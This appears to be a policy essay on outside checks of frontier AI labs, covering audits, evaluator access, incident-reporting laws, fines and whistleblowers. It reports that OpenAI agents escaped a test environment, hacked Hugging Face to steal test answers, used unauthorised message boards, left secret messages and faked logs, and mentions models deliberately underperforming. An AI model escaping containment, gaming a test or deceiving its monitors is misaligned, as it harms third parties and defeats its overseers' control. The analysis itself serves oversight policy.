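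Reading answers to a questionnaire is much easier than testing a frontier model. The AI Office's evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people. When the Code came out in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted faster hiring and much better pay for technical staff, pointing out that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite having no regulation to enforce.

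They also worried about the workload. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. The AI Office can't test all of those models thoroughly, but testing a few may be enough if labs expect this and can't predict which models it will choose.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

Most outside checking still depends on the lab's consent. The best-documented recent case is an inquiry after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and an unusually full account of the terms they worked under.

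OpenAI set the investigation period as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier episodes from training, where models had used unauthorised message boards since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the models did and why, including one that OpenAI had added. They also agreed that the investigators would not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. The investigation also left out questions such as whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances.

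OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had over 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators needed those models to get through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

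On the other hand, the inquiry was serious. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data. To check whether the final set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the models' message board and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. They concluded that they had the transcripts behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text.

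Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators worried a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. The report's findings are therefore more reliable than inferences drawn from its omissions.

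### Auditors by White House agreement

The Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers but has endorsed voluntary outside audits. Under a White House accord signed on 29 September 2026, six companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to do so.

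The accord's deadline falls a year before the Illinois duty begins, and the accord includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code. But the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies might choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. The accord creates no legal duty, though a company that missed the deadline would break a commitment to the president, which might hurt the company.

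### Can outsiders do the job?

The shortage of people qualified to carry out compulsory checks is a good argument for delaying them, as Illinois has done, but a weak one against requiring them at all, since firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to hire them. The shortage is also less of a problem for audits than for evaluations. An audit firm can bring in a few technical experts to help it check records, whereas testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes scarcer skills.

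The auditor's dependence on the lab is harder to fix. The Illinois rules bar an auditor from owning shares in the lab or earning a bonus for a clean report, but the lab still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. The METR and Redwood team feared that a lab would respond to a critical auditor by ending outside checks altogether, and a legal duty to be audited at least prevents that.

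Evidence from another industry suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. A state could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily for AI audits, though none of the laws discussed here does so. Rechecking would be more difficult, because AI capabilities are harder to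 measure than emissions.

Labs also have sound reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build them, and outside access creates another way for model weights or trade secrets to leak. Secure rooms and confidentiality agreements can deal with much of this, as the OpenAI inquiry showed, but readers still can't tell a necessary redaction from a convenient one. As an easy partial solution, regulators could require evaluators to attach a statement like METR and Redwood's, vouching that the redactions hide nothing important.

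Outside evaluators face the same scientific limits as the lab, since weak elicitation or a model that deliberately underperforms can give them a falsely reassuring result too. Access to the model's reasoning and internal activations can help, but it doesn't remove the doubt. If a second team also finds nothing, the result is most reassuring when that team used different methods from the lab's, because the two teams are then less likely to have missed the same thing.

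## What must a lab report after an incident, and what does a false statement cost it?

A lab and its outside evaluators can miss a dangerous capability, but harm caused by the model may still reveal it. Incident reporting is therefore a check that doesn't depend on tests before release. A lab can choose an easy test, but it has much less control over what a model does once hackers, criminals and ordinary users can use it. If a lab says its model is bad at hacking and later has to report that the model broke into a bank, officials have good reason to revisit the earlier statement.

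This check comes late, possibly after people have been hurt. It also relies on the lab noticing the incident and recognising that the law covers it.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
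- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers near misses. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 wouldn't require the lab to report the theft until it led to harm. Late amendments to the bill are part of the reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that they had narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm.

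New York covers the same kinds of incident as California but sets a shorter deadline. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators got the deadline shortened to 72 hours, and the period also starts when a lab reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). SB 1047 had a similar 72-hour rule, described by the law blog Inside Global Tech, but it covered a broader class of events.

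| Instrument | What the lab must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm in certain ways | 72 hours after learning of the event or reasonably believing that it occurred |
| SB 53 | The four kinds listed above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same four kinds | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger |
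| EU Code | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

The EU deadlines start when the lab learns that its model was involved. Incidents that must be reported within five days include the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

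California's Office of Emergency Services receives labs' incident reports and also accepts reports from the public. It must keep them confidential, apart from an anonymised yearly summary starting in 2027. Confidentiality reduces the harm a lab risks by reporting, but it also means that reporting an incident doesn't correct what the lab has told its customers.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days hacking Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

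Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This looks right for the three kinds of incident that require harm, because no deaths or injuries were reported and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The deception clause is a closer call. The METR and Redwood inquiry found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert monitoring. SB 53 exempts such behavior only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", a narrower exemption than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of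 its own staff. OpenAI could reply that a test that rewards breaking through security also encourages this kind of deception.

The clause also requires that the behaviour demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which fairly describes what happened. But the risk must be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an attack on one software company demonstrated a greater risk of harm on that scale. The office may also not have had all the facts, since Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. A lab with a similar incident could now cite the office's answer as a reason not to report it.

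California's 15-day deadline starts when the lab discovers the incident, so a lab that monitors its models badly has less to report. This again gives labs an incentive not to look for problems. New York's "reasonable belief" rule helps only a little, because a lab that isn't monitoring its models has no grounds for such a belief either.

The hack fits better in the EU's five-day reporting category for cybersecurity breaches, although the rules are less clear for an attack that partly involved an unreleased model.

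### Would a broader rule have worked?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He had an obvious interest in saying so because he was running for Congress on AI safety at the time, but the bill's text mostly supports him. Its definition of an incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required deception or injury. Some doubt remains because the state would also have had to show that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure.

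The emergency office defended the narrower rule, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This is a sensible aim, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the November lawsuit. That number of reports seems manageable for even a small team, yet the figure came out through an investigation.

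SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated", but that is only partly true of incident reporting.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be extended to models in training or evaluation. The monitoring duty it proposed would address the problem of labs not looking for incidents. However, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wanted the duty to cover only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face but not their attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger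 rules to stop models getting around a lab's internal security.

The request came ten days before the legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills, and no amendment seems to have followed. In September, Mission Local was still describing the original reporting rules.

### The state sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the hack anyway and sued OpenAI in November. The complaint's first page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, although a suit under the unfair-competition law can also enforce other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

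These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the suit seems to single OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar breakouts within days of OpenAI.

A harsh response to this incident could discourage testing for dangerous capabilities, because the agents escaped during such a test. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states demanded that OpenAI stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. They had good reason to worry about an unsafe test, but if labs conclude that they can avoid subpoenas by not testing for hacking ability, some will test less. It would be better to penalise poor containment than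 the testing itself.

### What a lab may not say

SB 53 bars frontier developers from materially misleading people about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it should also apply to blog posts and interviews.

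SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". If a lab announces that its model can't help with biological weapons after asking it 20 easy questions, the staff may sincerely believe this, but a court could find the belief unreasonable because they had checked so little. The reasonableness condition is the closest SB 53 comes to a standard for elicitation, and no court has applied it yet.

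The exception protects a lab more when the lab's own rules are unclear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that its claim to have followed its framework was reasonable, even if a judge interpreted the framework differently.

New York's amended act largely follows California's approach. The EU's AI Act differs in that its penalty applies to what a provider tells the regulator. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Because the rule covers incomplete information, a lab that sends only its reassuring results has broken it, even if those results are accurate.

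These rules do little about a lab that never ran the test. Such a lab can truthfully and safely say, "We have not assessed whether this model can help design a pathogen." It would also be literally true to say, "We have no evidence that this model can help design a pathogen," although a court might find that misleading if it implied that the lab had tested the model. The ban works well against a lab that conceals a clear result, and somewhat against one that interprets an unclear result implausibly. When a lab skips a test, the state has to rely on whatever testing the lab promised in its framework.

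### Does the ban reward silence?

If a lab can be fined for a false statement but not for saying nothing, a cautious lawyer will advise it to say less. The California lawsuit gives this worry some support, because part of the case rests on safety assurances that OpenAI gave voluntarily.

The publication duties limit how far a large lab can take this advice. A lab that left an alarming result out of its transparency report would risk breaking both the duty to publish and the ban on misleading statements. It could still write a vague summary, or drop the long technical appendices that some labs publish voluntarily. Outside experts would then lose details that they learn a lot from.

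The good-faith exception probably reduces the loss of information. Without it, a lab that honestly published a preliminary finding could have been fined when later tests contradicted it, so labs would have had more reason to publish nothing. The exception does make some misleading statements harder to punish, and the Assembly committee listed it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

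So the ban may make labs vaguer, but it is unlikely to stop them from saying anything about released models. They are more likely to stay silent about models they use only in-house, because the public has no right to see even a summary of the lab's assessments of them.

### Are the fines large enough?

In the earlier example, a lab could expect a thorough test to cost it $65 million, mostly because the result might call for expensive safeguards. A fine deters the lab from skipping the test only if the expected fine is more than $65 million.

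SB 53 fines only large developers, up to $1 million per violation. Violations include false statements, unreported incidents, missing documents and breaches of the lab's own framework. Even if the state were certain to catch the lab, a $1 million fine would be less than a sixtieth of the $65 million the lab saves. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which hardly changes the comparison. Both states had considered higher maximums, though these were also below $65 million. The California committee's analysis records a cut from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster reports that New York's amendment reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million.

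The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. An 11% chance of the full fine would then cost the lab more than $65 million on average:

0.11 × 600 = $66 million.

In the earlier example of a lab that must spend $200 million on safeguards if it admits that its model is dangerous, assume that a lab caught lying must pay for the same safeguards plus a fine, with no other costs. Honesty is then cheaper on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 99.5% with a $1 million fine, or above 25% with a $600 million fine.

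The Commission won't necessarily impose the maximum. Fines must be proportionate, and a cooperative company might pay far less for a first offence. If the fine were $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the company would save slightly more than it paid, even if it were certain to be caught.

These sums also leave out several things. A lab can commit many violations by repeating a false claim about each new model, although it may also save the cost of testing each time. Paying a fine doesn't excuse the lab from installing the safeguards. And an official finding that a lab lied about catastrophic risk could drive away customers, investors and staff, which would probably hurt a company of this size far more than losing $1 million.

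Older laws may also carry larger penalties than SB 53. The Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a guide for compliance staff, reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total depends largely on how the court counts violations. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and 26,000 violations would come to $65 million. The state has also asked for an order to stop the unsafe practices, which a lab might fear more than any of these fines.

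### Employees who know

A larger fine achieves little if nobody finds out about the violation. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Employees are often the only people who know that a lab skipped a test or rewrote an awkward conclusion.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A lab may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to keep them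 quiet. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Large labs must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Directors would then find it harder to claim they didn't know about the concerns.

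SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may not count as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protection, which matters if a lab hires outsiders to test its models.

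The chapter also doesn't protect people who talk to journalists, though some of the early information about OpenAI's testing came from such people. The attorneys general's letter cites a Reuters report in which four people familiar with the company's practices said staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its evaluations. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against anyone for protected whistleblowing.

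New York's act has no equivalent chapter on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, offers broader protection. It includes contractors and protects public disclosures in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

Whistleblowers are most useful when a lab has hidden a result or broken a written promise, because they can point to a document. An employee who thinks a test was too weak has a harder case. If the lab's framework allowed the weak test, the lab broke no promise by running it. The employee would then need reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger, and the best evidence for that would come from a thorough test, which the lab didn't run.
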